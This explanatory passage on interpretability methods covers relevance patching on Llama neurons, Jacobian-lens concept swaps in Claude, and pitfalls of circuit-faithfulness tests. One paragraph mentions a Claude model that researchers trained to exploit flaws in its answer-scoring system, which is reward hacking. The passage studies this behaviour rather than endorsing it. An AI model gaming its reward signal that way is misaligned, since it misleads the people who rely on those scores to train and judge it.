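The team scored the neurons with RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies a neuron's value by a gradient, but it changes the backward pass to reduce the errors that come from approximating a curve with a straight line.

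Llama's MLPs, for example, use a function called SiLU:

SiLU(x) = x × σ(x)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Setting x to zero would therefore remove 1.76. The ordinary gradient at that point is 1.09, which gives an estimate of 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. At x = −1.28, the output is −0.28, but the gradient is almost exactly zero, so the estimate misses the effect completely.

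RelP treats σ(x) as a constant during the backward pass. This gives the correct estimates, 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 and −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28. RelP also treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever two values multiply. In the toy model where the California and capitals features multiply to give 6, ordinary gradients credit each feature with the full 6, which adds up to 12. Halving the gradient gives each feature 3, so the total matches the result. The equal split is a convention, since removing either value would still reduce the result to 0.

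Integrated gradients, the main alternative, averages the slope over several points between a starting value and the actual one. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for it, while RelP needs one. RelP also gave better results in almost all their comparisons, and they report that it did best among attribution methods on MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

However, fixing the attention weights excludes the effect of queries and keys on where the model attends. RelP and attribution graphs both leave out this effect, whereas AtP\* corrects the estimate for queries and keys.

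### With and without a second prompt

Like attribution patching, RelP can compare a neuron's value with its value on a counterfactual prompt (a paired score) or with zero (an unpaired score).

Arora and colleagues tested both versions on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. One pair consists of "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Harder pairs put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team used 300 pairs of each of four types to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They then checked the chosen set for faithfulness and for completeness, which is whether ablating the set removes the behaviour.

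With paired scores, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both measures. In the unpaired test, the team chose neurons using only the original sentences. The sets needed were still much smaller with neurons than with most of the alternatives, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Researchers can therefore find a useful set of neurons without writing a second prompt, which matters when they don't know what to vary.

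The two versions may still find different neurons. As with the capitals feature on the Kobe Bryant prompt, only the unpaired score can detect a neuron that is equally active on both prompts. The unpaired test shows that the method can work without a counterfactual prompt. It doesn't show whether the method can work without any contrast, because it still measured the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

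### 257 neurons for one answer

For the capitals task, the team wrote 50 questions like the Dallas prompt. They used unpaired scores and dropped the contrast answer, measuring instead how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron can score high on this measure by raising the logits of several likely answers, even if it doesn't help the model choose "Austin" over the others.

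They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then read the neurons' labels, picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

| Group | Number of neurons | Examples of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
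| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Not listed |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Arora and colleagues find the match striking because they studied a different model and a different kind of component. But they already knew which groups to look for, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Finding a few neurons for each group among 257 is less surprising than if an automatic method had produced the groups.

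Their intervention tests are better evidence. They multiplied the activations of the neurons in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Rescaling the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the "state" group, where "Austin" stayed on top, much as it had when the state features were suppressed in Claude.

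Perhaps both models can work out from "capital" and "Dallas" that the question is about a state, even without the word "state". Another possibility for Llama is that the six "state" neurons do matter but some of the other 234 make up for them.

The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is in layer 23. The team then multiplied its value by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, rescaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is a milder change than reversing a head, as Yu and colleagues did, because the factor never goes below zero.

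Claude also answered "Texas" when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "say a capital" features. So both models give the result of the first step when the second is disrupted. But the Llama neuron may only signal that the answer should be a capital, while other neurons supply the knowledge of which city that is.

### Checking labels with further prompts

All of these conclusions depend on the labels. For Llama's neurons, the labels came from an earlier project in which a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron. The project kept the description from which another model could best predict when the neuron would be active. Even the best of the 20 may be incomplete. For example, one neuron that helps to produce "Austin" is labeled "words ending in 'un'".

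A label summarises where a neuron or feature is active in ordinary text, and only some of that activity may matter for a given prompt. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues counted as representing Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They could reasonably ignore this for a question about Jordan's sport, but the same label would be misleading for a business text.

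Researchers can check a label by writing new prompts on which competing labels predict different results. For the Dallas question, three prompts would be enough to separate three of the groups:

| New prompt | Dallas | Texas | Say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Houston is | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The largest city in the state containing Dallas is | Active | Active | Inactive |
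| The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If a supposed Texas feature were inactive on the Houston prompt, it would probably represent Dallas instead. If it were inactive on the largest-city question, it might be promoting "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of the third prompt when they prepared the swap, and the graph had the same structure, with Oakland in place of Dallas, California in place of Texas, and Sacramento in place of Austin.

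When a subject is narrow enough, researchers can test every possible prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity for every sum, which let them distinguish a feature that responds to sums ending in 5 from one that responds to sums of about 92. A similar table of cities and questions would be a much stronger check on a Texas feature than a few examples of text.

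Testing a feature on new prompts can also show what its label leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One feature seemed to represent those flaws, because in ordinary documents it was active almost only where the text described them. They then tried 100 short questions and statements, formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The feature was active on all 100, but on only one when they removed the conversation format. The label was accurate, but it left out that the feature was active whenever the model acted as an assistant.

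### How far single neurons can be interpreted

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that neural networks seem obscure largely because of poor tools and a lack of imagination. According to the Hindustan Times, one of his examples was a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

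He then turned to GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues had used for causal tracing. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

The sample is large enough that chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning. A broad label like "pointed objects" can cover many seemingly unrelated cases, so it needs testing on new examples where it could fail, such as the dobermann and the snail. Even a correct main meaning may not be the one that matters for a particular answer, as with the neuron for words ending in "un".

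Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such labels can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something different when combined with another neuron. It is also too early to know whether the approach will work for the millions of neurons in the largest models.

Arora and colleagues show that a small set of neurons can control an answer. That could be true even if each of those neurons also has other uses, so their results don't settle whether each neuron has a single main meaning. Their circuit for Austin contains 257 neurons. If the 70% success rate also held in Llama, about 77 of them would have no single main meaning, and researchers would still have to work out how the other 180 combine.

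## France replaced by another country: the Jacobian lens experiments

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude, they checked only one answer, the capital. If a model uses the same representation of a place for every question about it, the same replacement should change other answers too. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They replaced France with China inside the model, making the same change for prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

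### A direction for every word

To make this change, researchers need a direction in the model's state that stands for France. Researchers label a sparse autoencoder's directions only after training. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the label. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues compute it separately for each layer:

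1. Run the model on a text and take its state at one position in that layer.
2. Calculate how a small change in each number of that state would change each number of the final layer's state, at the same position and every later one. The table of these slopes is a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the model's training data. Call the result J.
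4. Combine J with u, the learned direction that gives "France" its logit at the end of the model:

v_France = Jᵀ u_France

Apart from a normalisation step, v_France is the gradient of the logit of "France", averaged over 1,000 unrelated texts. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but takes them from the prompt under study. If that prompt told the model to write "France" when the answer is yes, a direction for "yes" would raise the logit of "France" despite having nothing to do with the country. Averaging over unrelated texts would almost eliminate this effect.

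To read a state, researchers measure how far it points along each word's direction and list the highest-scoring words. The studies of GPT-2 that found the country before the capital used a method called the logit lens, which compares intermediate states directly with the final layer's directions. This method relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer. The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, and it was better than the logit lens at finding known intermediate concepts, even when the team averaged over only 10 texts.

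Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, useful words from about layer 38 to layer 92, and then mainly the next word of the output. The early noise could simply mean that the lens fails there, so the team also ran a test that didn't depend on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they ended with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

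blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

In early layers, the state changed gradually as α increased from 0 to 1. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country's normal state as α increased, then switched abruptly to the other's. Something in the model does seem to change around that depth.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the J-lens needs no second network, and each of its directions is already labeled with a word. But it has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, and it misses information that the model uses but isn't disposed to put into words. A few word directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's states. Excluding features that just promote the next token, only about 15% of autoencoder features lined up with a small set of word directions, even in the layers with the most overlap.

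### Exchanging France for China

For the swap, the team splits a state h into an amount of France, an amount of China and everything else, then exchanges the two amounts:

h = a v_France + b v_China + rest

new h = b v_France + a v_China + rest

In an invented example, the state is (4.6, 0.8, 5), France's direction is (1, 0, 0), and China's is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state contains 4 units of France and 1 of China, with (0, 0, 5) left over. Swapping the two amounts gives (3.4, 3.2, 5). Measuring the original state along each direction separately would have given 4.6 and 3.4 instead of 4 and 1, because the directions overlap. Solving for both amounts together avoids counting part of France as China.

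The team made this swap at every token and across a band of middle layers. Unlike the Texas swap, it required no second prompt, because China's direction comes from the lens, and no choice of strength, because China's direction is given the same strength France's had.

The full test used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. Every item replaced every other item in its category, which gave 48 trials per category and 192 in total. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the inserted item became the model's first choice.

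Replacement succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries (88%) and in none with number words. It succeeded in 76 of all 192 trials (40%), which leaves 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, with a higher success rate for months. When the team doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, total successes rose to 101 (53%). In most failed trials, the model still gave its original answer.

Swaps worked best when the original word's direction was already strong in the state, as it was for countries. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its representation of them may not match the directions for number words. The 88% comes from only four countries, so it may not hold for obscure ones.

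### Why four answers are better evidence than one

If only the capital changed, from "Paris" to "Beijing", we couldn't tell whether the model used the new country or the swap had directly promoted one word. Testing other questions helps separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Capital | Language | Continent | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions use a shared representation of the country | Beijing | Chinese | Asia | Yuan |
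| The swap changes a copy used only for capitals | Beijing | No change | No change | No change |
| China's direction just promotes "Beijing" | Beijing | No change, or "Beijing" | No change, or "Beijing" | No change, or "Beijing" |

All four answers are expected only if the model uses the same representation of the country for each question. The swap is the same in every prompt and contains no information about the question, so the model must combine the new country with the question to produce the right kind of answer. This is the reverse of the RAVEL test, where a successful swap changed a city's country but left its continent unchanged.

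The results show that Claude uses a common format for the country across the four questions, but not that it stores the country only once. The swap covers every token and many layers, so it could overwrite several copies at once if they all used the same direction for France. Anthropic therefore goes too far in arguing that the swap would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

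China's direction might also make "Beijing", "Asia" and "Yuan" all more likely, with the question determining which one the model outputs. Deng and colleagues' country swaps in Gemma did not rule this out either. An arithmetic prompt, "(4+17)\*2+7=", gives some evidence against it. Claude computes 21 and then 42 on its way to 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The number 63 has no special association with either answer, so the model must have calculated with it. But a model could calculate with numbers and still retrieve a country's facts all together.

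Deng and colleagues' country swaps succeeded more often than swaps using the word directions, but they used features chosen from prompts about those countries. The word directions come from unrelated texts, so the objection that the search creates what it finds applies less to them than to directions found by DAS.

A shared representation may control only some of what the model does with a concept. The team gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the question's tokens. Claude then identified the language as French, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. Other information about the language must be enough to keep the text in Spanish.

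### Countries that the prompt only implies

The word "France" appears in all the prompts above. The team also wrote 50 two-step questions that never name the intermediate concept, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the team chose replacements at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

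The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check, the team swapped either the intermediate concepts or the final answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

They also tested whether the word directions matter more than the rest of the concept's representation. For a concept such as China, they averaged the model's states over prompts that imply it in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split the result into a part made from 25 word directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts:

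| What the team swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' word directions | 60% |
| The part made from 25 word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held at their original strengths | 6% |

The part made from word directions typically explained only 10–15% of the variance in the representation, yet swapping it worked more than twice as often as swapping the remainder. The last row suggests that the remainder acts mostly by changing the word directions in later layers. But holding those directions fixed also keeps the original country in the state, so any small effect the remainder has by other routes may not be enough to change the top answer.

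### Suppressing the word directions

To test whether the model could answer without them, the team removed the ten strongest word directions from the state at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words that were already among the ten most likely outputs, to avoid removing the answer itself.

Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less than answers to two-step questions did. With suppression across the widest band of layers, results on other tasks varied:

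| Little or no change | Well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions, where accuracy was close to zero |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation and summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and sonnets |

The evidence is mixed for Anthropic's claim that recalling simple facts doesn't involve these word directions. Multiple-choice questions list the right answer, and SQuAD includes it in the passage, so neither requires the model to produce a fact from memory. TriviaQA does, and performance on it fell sharply. Some trivia questions contain a hidden step, which may explain part of the drop, but the results don't show that all one-step recall survives.

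They do suggest a difference between two kinds of question about capitals. "The capital of France is" names the country, so the model can begin its recall from that word. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't name Texas, so the model has to work out the state and make it available for recalling the capital. Suppression may remove the state before then, so we expect the Dallas question to fail more often.

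Writing down the intermediate step should help. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, suppression hurt Claude's performance much less when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Similarly, once a model has written that Dallas is in Texas, it only has to recall the capital of Texas.

Replacing France changes the answer to a one-step question, even though one-step recall can still succeed under suppression. As with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the rest of the state may be enough to produce "Paris" when France's direction is only removed, but too weak to outweigh China's direction when that replaces it.

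The effect of suppressing a single concept depended on the depth at which it was suppressed. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and the team asked Claude to name either the country or a different one. Across 63 prompts of this kind, removing the implied concept's direction in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept. But when Claude was supposed to avoid the concept, removing the direction made Claude name it about five times as often. Removing the direction of another concept from the same category had a smaller effect.

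In layers 75 to 92, removing the direction made Claude less likely to name the implied concept under either instruction. France's direction seems to help the model output "France" in late layers, but in earlier layers the model also relies on it to avoid outputting "France". We therefore can't infer what the model uses a direction for from its name alone.

### Overlapping words and longer names

About 25 word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this count may overstate the number of separate ideas, because several words can describe one object or scene. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues found only about six of the words at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any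 single layer.

This overlap also matters for the swaps. A prompt about France might activate "French" and "Paris" as well as "France", and swapping "France" for "China" would leave much of those other directions in place. Some swaps may fail because these directions remain, not because the model lacks a shared representation.

The lens also has no single direction for a name like "Buenos Aires" if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens, and swaps work much less often for such concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens". They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word without using it, then compared the model's average state at the end of those passages with its average state before other words.

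This gave them one direction for the whole name "Tchaikovsky". When they replaced that direction with the one for "Beethoven" in a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swaps with the template lens worked about as well for long names as for short ones. However, researchers have to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, in place of the intermediate step.

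Outside researchers can't change Claude's internal activations, so they have to test the method on other models. Neel Nanda's external commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have released code for computing the lens, along with the prompts from their main experiments, so others can repeat the country swaps on models they run themselves.

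## How an attribution is tested, and how the tests fail

Replacing France with China tests one representation at a time. Researchers often make the larger claim that a whole circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) produces an answer. If 200 neurons produce the answer, the model should still give it when only those neurons work normally, and stop giving it when only those neurons are removed.

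Arora and colleagues give formulas for both expectations. Write m for the average logit difference over a set of prompts, and call it m₀ when every component under study is ablated:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so a low number is good, despite the name.

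In an invented example, the full model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin" by 4. With everything ablated it still prefers "Paris" by 1, perhaps because the word is more common. The circuit alone gives 3.4, and the model without the circuit gives 1.6:

faithfulness = (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8

completeness = (1.6 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.2

Subtracting m₀ keeps the circuit from getting credit for a preference that exists without it.

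A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and fail the completeness test. Suppose components A and B can each produce "Paris" alone, and a researcher has found only A. Keeping only A preserves the answer, so faithfulness is 1. But B still produces the answer when A is removed, so completeness is also 1, the worst result. Adding B to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in Gemma. Including more features brought the score closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly.

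An average near 100% may hide large errors on individual prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about John and Mary. In the original test, the circuit had recovered 87% of the model's average logit difference. On individual prompts the share varied widely, in a few cases reaching tens of thousands of percent.

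For example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts might be 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit seems to recover 100% of the full model's logit difference, even though it recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Averaging those two percentages instead would give 187.5%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores when they averaged per-prompt percentages.

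### What to put in place of the missing parts

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its value with zero, its average over a set of prompts, or its value on a counterfactual prompt. The table shows what each choice does to three invented features on "The capital of France is". The average is over 40 capital questions, one per country.

| Feature | Normal value | Zero | Average | Value from the Germany prompt |
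|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Capital city | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a proposed circuit leaves out the "capital city" feature. Zero ablation sets that feature to zero, so the model may stop naming capitals, which would give the circuit a poor score. The other two methods leave the feature at 5, so the omission doesn't lower the score. Averaging over ordinary text instead of capital questions would bring the feature close to zero, much as zero ablation does.

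Neither verdict is wrong. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can do everything the answer requires, including recognising that the answer should be a capital. The other methods test only whether the circuit can pick the right capital, given that the answer should be one. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so no circuit is best for a set of prompts independently of the ablation method.

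They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Copying them from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting them to zero removes information the program needs. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with three methods based on values from other inputs, and the searches seemed to miss part of it. After Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the searches and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three found it perfectly.

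Tests that use average values can also give different results from tests that use counterfactual values. If the values outside the circuit come from the Germany prompt, they push the model toward "Berlin", whereas average values favour no particular country. Miller and colleagues found this effect in Pythia-2.8B, on questions about which of three sports an athlete played. When they replaced all the model's internal values with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 0% with values from another athlete, who always played a different sport. The circuit they were testing also scored 0% with the other athlete's values, but did much better with averages. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport rather than find a full circuit.

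For the circuit about John and Mary, seemingly minor choices moved the score in both directions:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, not only where the circuit says a component is inactive | Lower |
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
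| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |

The third change is the most worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so testing connections matches their claim better than the test that gave 87%. A researcher who had tested connections first might have trusted the circuit less, or found a different one.

### New prompts and random circuits

When researchers choose the components that score best on a set of prompts, their choice will partly reflect quirks of those prompts. They therefore test the chosen circuit on other prompts, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement.

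A test on new prompts can only show that an attribution holds across the ways those prompts differ from the old ones. A circuit for capitals might work for countries that were not in the search but fail when the question is reworded. The experiments with Warsaw and London give reason to expect this, because the wording often mattered more than the country. Holding out both countries and wordings from the search would test whether the circuit generalizes to each. A "France" feature can only be tested on new wordings and new questions, because the prompts must still be about France.

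Another control is to score random circuits of the same size. This gives the score a circuit can get when its components are chosen without regard to the task, which may be high if the ablation does little damage. But random circuits are easy to beat when most components hardly affect the answer. A stronger control draws components with similar activity from the same layers and tokens. Lu and colleagues used this stricter kind of control when they compared expert 69 with the other active experts in its layer.

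Both controls test whether the choice of components was an accident, but not whether the label is right. Checking the label requires asking the model related questions, such as the one about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team.

### The benchmark for circuits

MIB, the benchmark that compares ways of finding a city's country, also has a track for finding circuits. It compares methods on four kinds of task:

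- Sentences about two people, such as John and Mary.
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states.
- School science questions, also multiple-choice, in an easier and a harder set.

Mueller and colleagues fixed the counterfactual for every prompt, so that all methods are tested on the same task. They also kept a private test set, in which the sentences about people contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

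Most methods give every connection a score and keep the highest ones. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

CPR = area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size

CMD = area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the best CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 raises CPR but worsens CMD, because it is 0.4 away from the model's normal behaviour. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help the model succeed, while CMD is suited to finding everything that affects its answer, including components that work against it. The two scores can diverge a lot. Arad and colleagues report that one method has a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 on sentences about people, which means its circuits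 favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model does.

Random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A circuit would score 0.75 if it recovered nothing until it included more than half of the model. Its distance from 1 would stay at 1 up to a size of 50%, which contributes 0.5 to the score, and then fall in a straight line to 0 at full size, which contributes 0.25.

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to the connections between components instead of the components themselves. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, the best method on average was EAP-IG-inputs, a version that averages the gradient over five points between the counterfactual input and the original one. Its lead was small, with a mean CMD of about 0.07 over the 11 combinations of model and task, compared with just under 0.08 for the basic version.

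Measuring every connection's effect exactly did not guarantee a better circuit. On sentences about people, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and the results may not predict what happens when thousands are ablated together.

They also included a model trained to implement a known circuit. Here the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. The methods therefore rank differently when the right circuit is known. But even a known circuit depends on how one defines ablation, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer.

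For the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their hybrid version averages the scores from three forms of edge attribution patching and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated each connection's score on repeated samples of the training prompts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

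The hybrid scored best on CPR. In GPT-2 small, for example, it scored 2.43 on sentences about people, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Nikankin and colleagues' method did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues name no overall winner because the best method depends on the measure.

A more recent result comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested RelP on the Llama-3.1 tasks. They report the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the others. Averaged over the five, however, RelP and basic edge attribution patching both score 0.08. The table compares these methods by CMD on some of the tasks, with lower scores better:

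| Method | People, GPT-2 | People, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
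| Dropping unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |
| RelP | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The newer methods have improved some scores, but CMD scores on the sentences about people had little room to improve. The gains are also uneven. Dropping unstable connections gave the best scores on people but did much worse than the baselines on Llama's colour questions. A general ranking would be risky because the table has gaps, and Arad and colleagues didn't compare how much computation the submissions need.

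The benchmark is only indirect evidence about capitals, because none of the tasks in this track asks the model to complete a factual sentence. The science questions require knowledge, but they list the possible answers, and the Rome and Paris pair showed that a model can use such a list to find its answer.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

DAS learns a direction by testing whether patching it changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues show how such a patch can succeed even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. They start with a network that simply returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

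hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Now take an input of 1 and patch in values from an input of 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. But suppose we patch along the diagonal direction between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4). Its part along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0), so the patched units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is

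2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly without changing the unit that carries the input. It uses the difference in the disconnected unit's value between the two inputs to switch on the inactive unit.

Transformers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences about John and Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about whether to ignore the first or second name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the later ones, and earlier work had found no significant role for it.

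They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then patched in values from sentences with the names in the opposite order:

| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
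| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. If the part of the direction that can reach the output carries the signal, removing the rest should make no difference, but doing so removed most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect (127.5%) after a similar removal, and further experiments on the mechanism also supported that direction.

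The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two real signals about the order of the names, which normally cancel out, and that patching one direction upsets the balance. In the network with three units, the choice between the two interpretations is arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer turns the diagonal direction into the one the network uses. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their toy example. For GPT-2, they reply that such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's values with those of the residual stream, which are separate components. Their argument also implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all of these layers hold pairs of signals that cancel so neatly.

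A researcher who finds a "France" direction inside an MLP can run two quick checks, patching the whole layer and patching the direction without its disconnected part. If the effect shrinks sharply in both cases, the original patch probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Later layers that compensate

The opposite error is to dismiss a component that matters, which can happen when backup heads like those described earlier make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one component can activate normally inactive backups in later layers.

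Researchers can check whether later components compensate for an ablated layer by running the ablation twice, the second time holding all later components at their original values. Suppose the layer directly adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin". If the first ablation lowers the difference by only 1 and the second lowers it by the full 3, later components must have made up for the other 2 in the first ablation.

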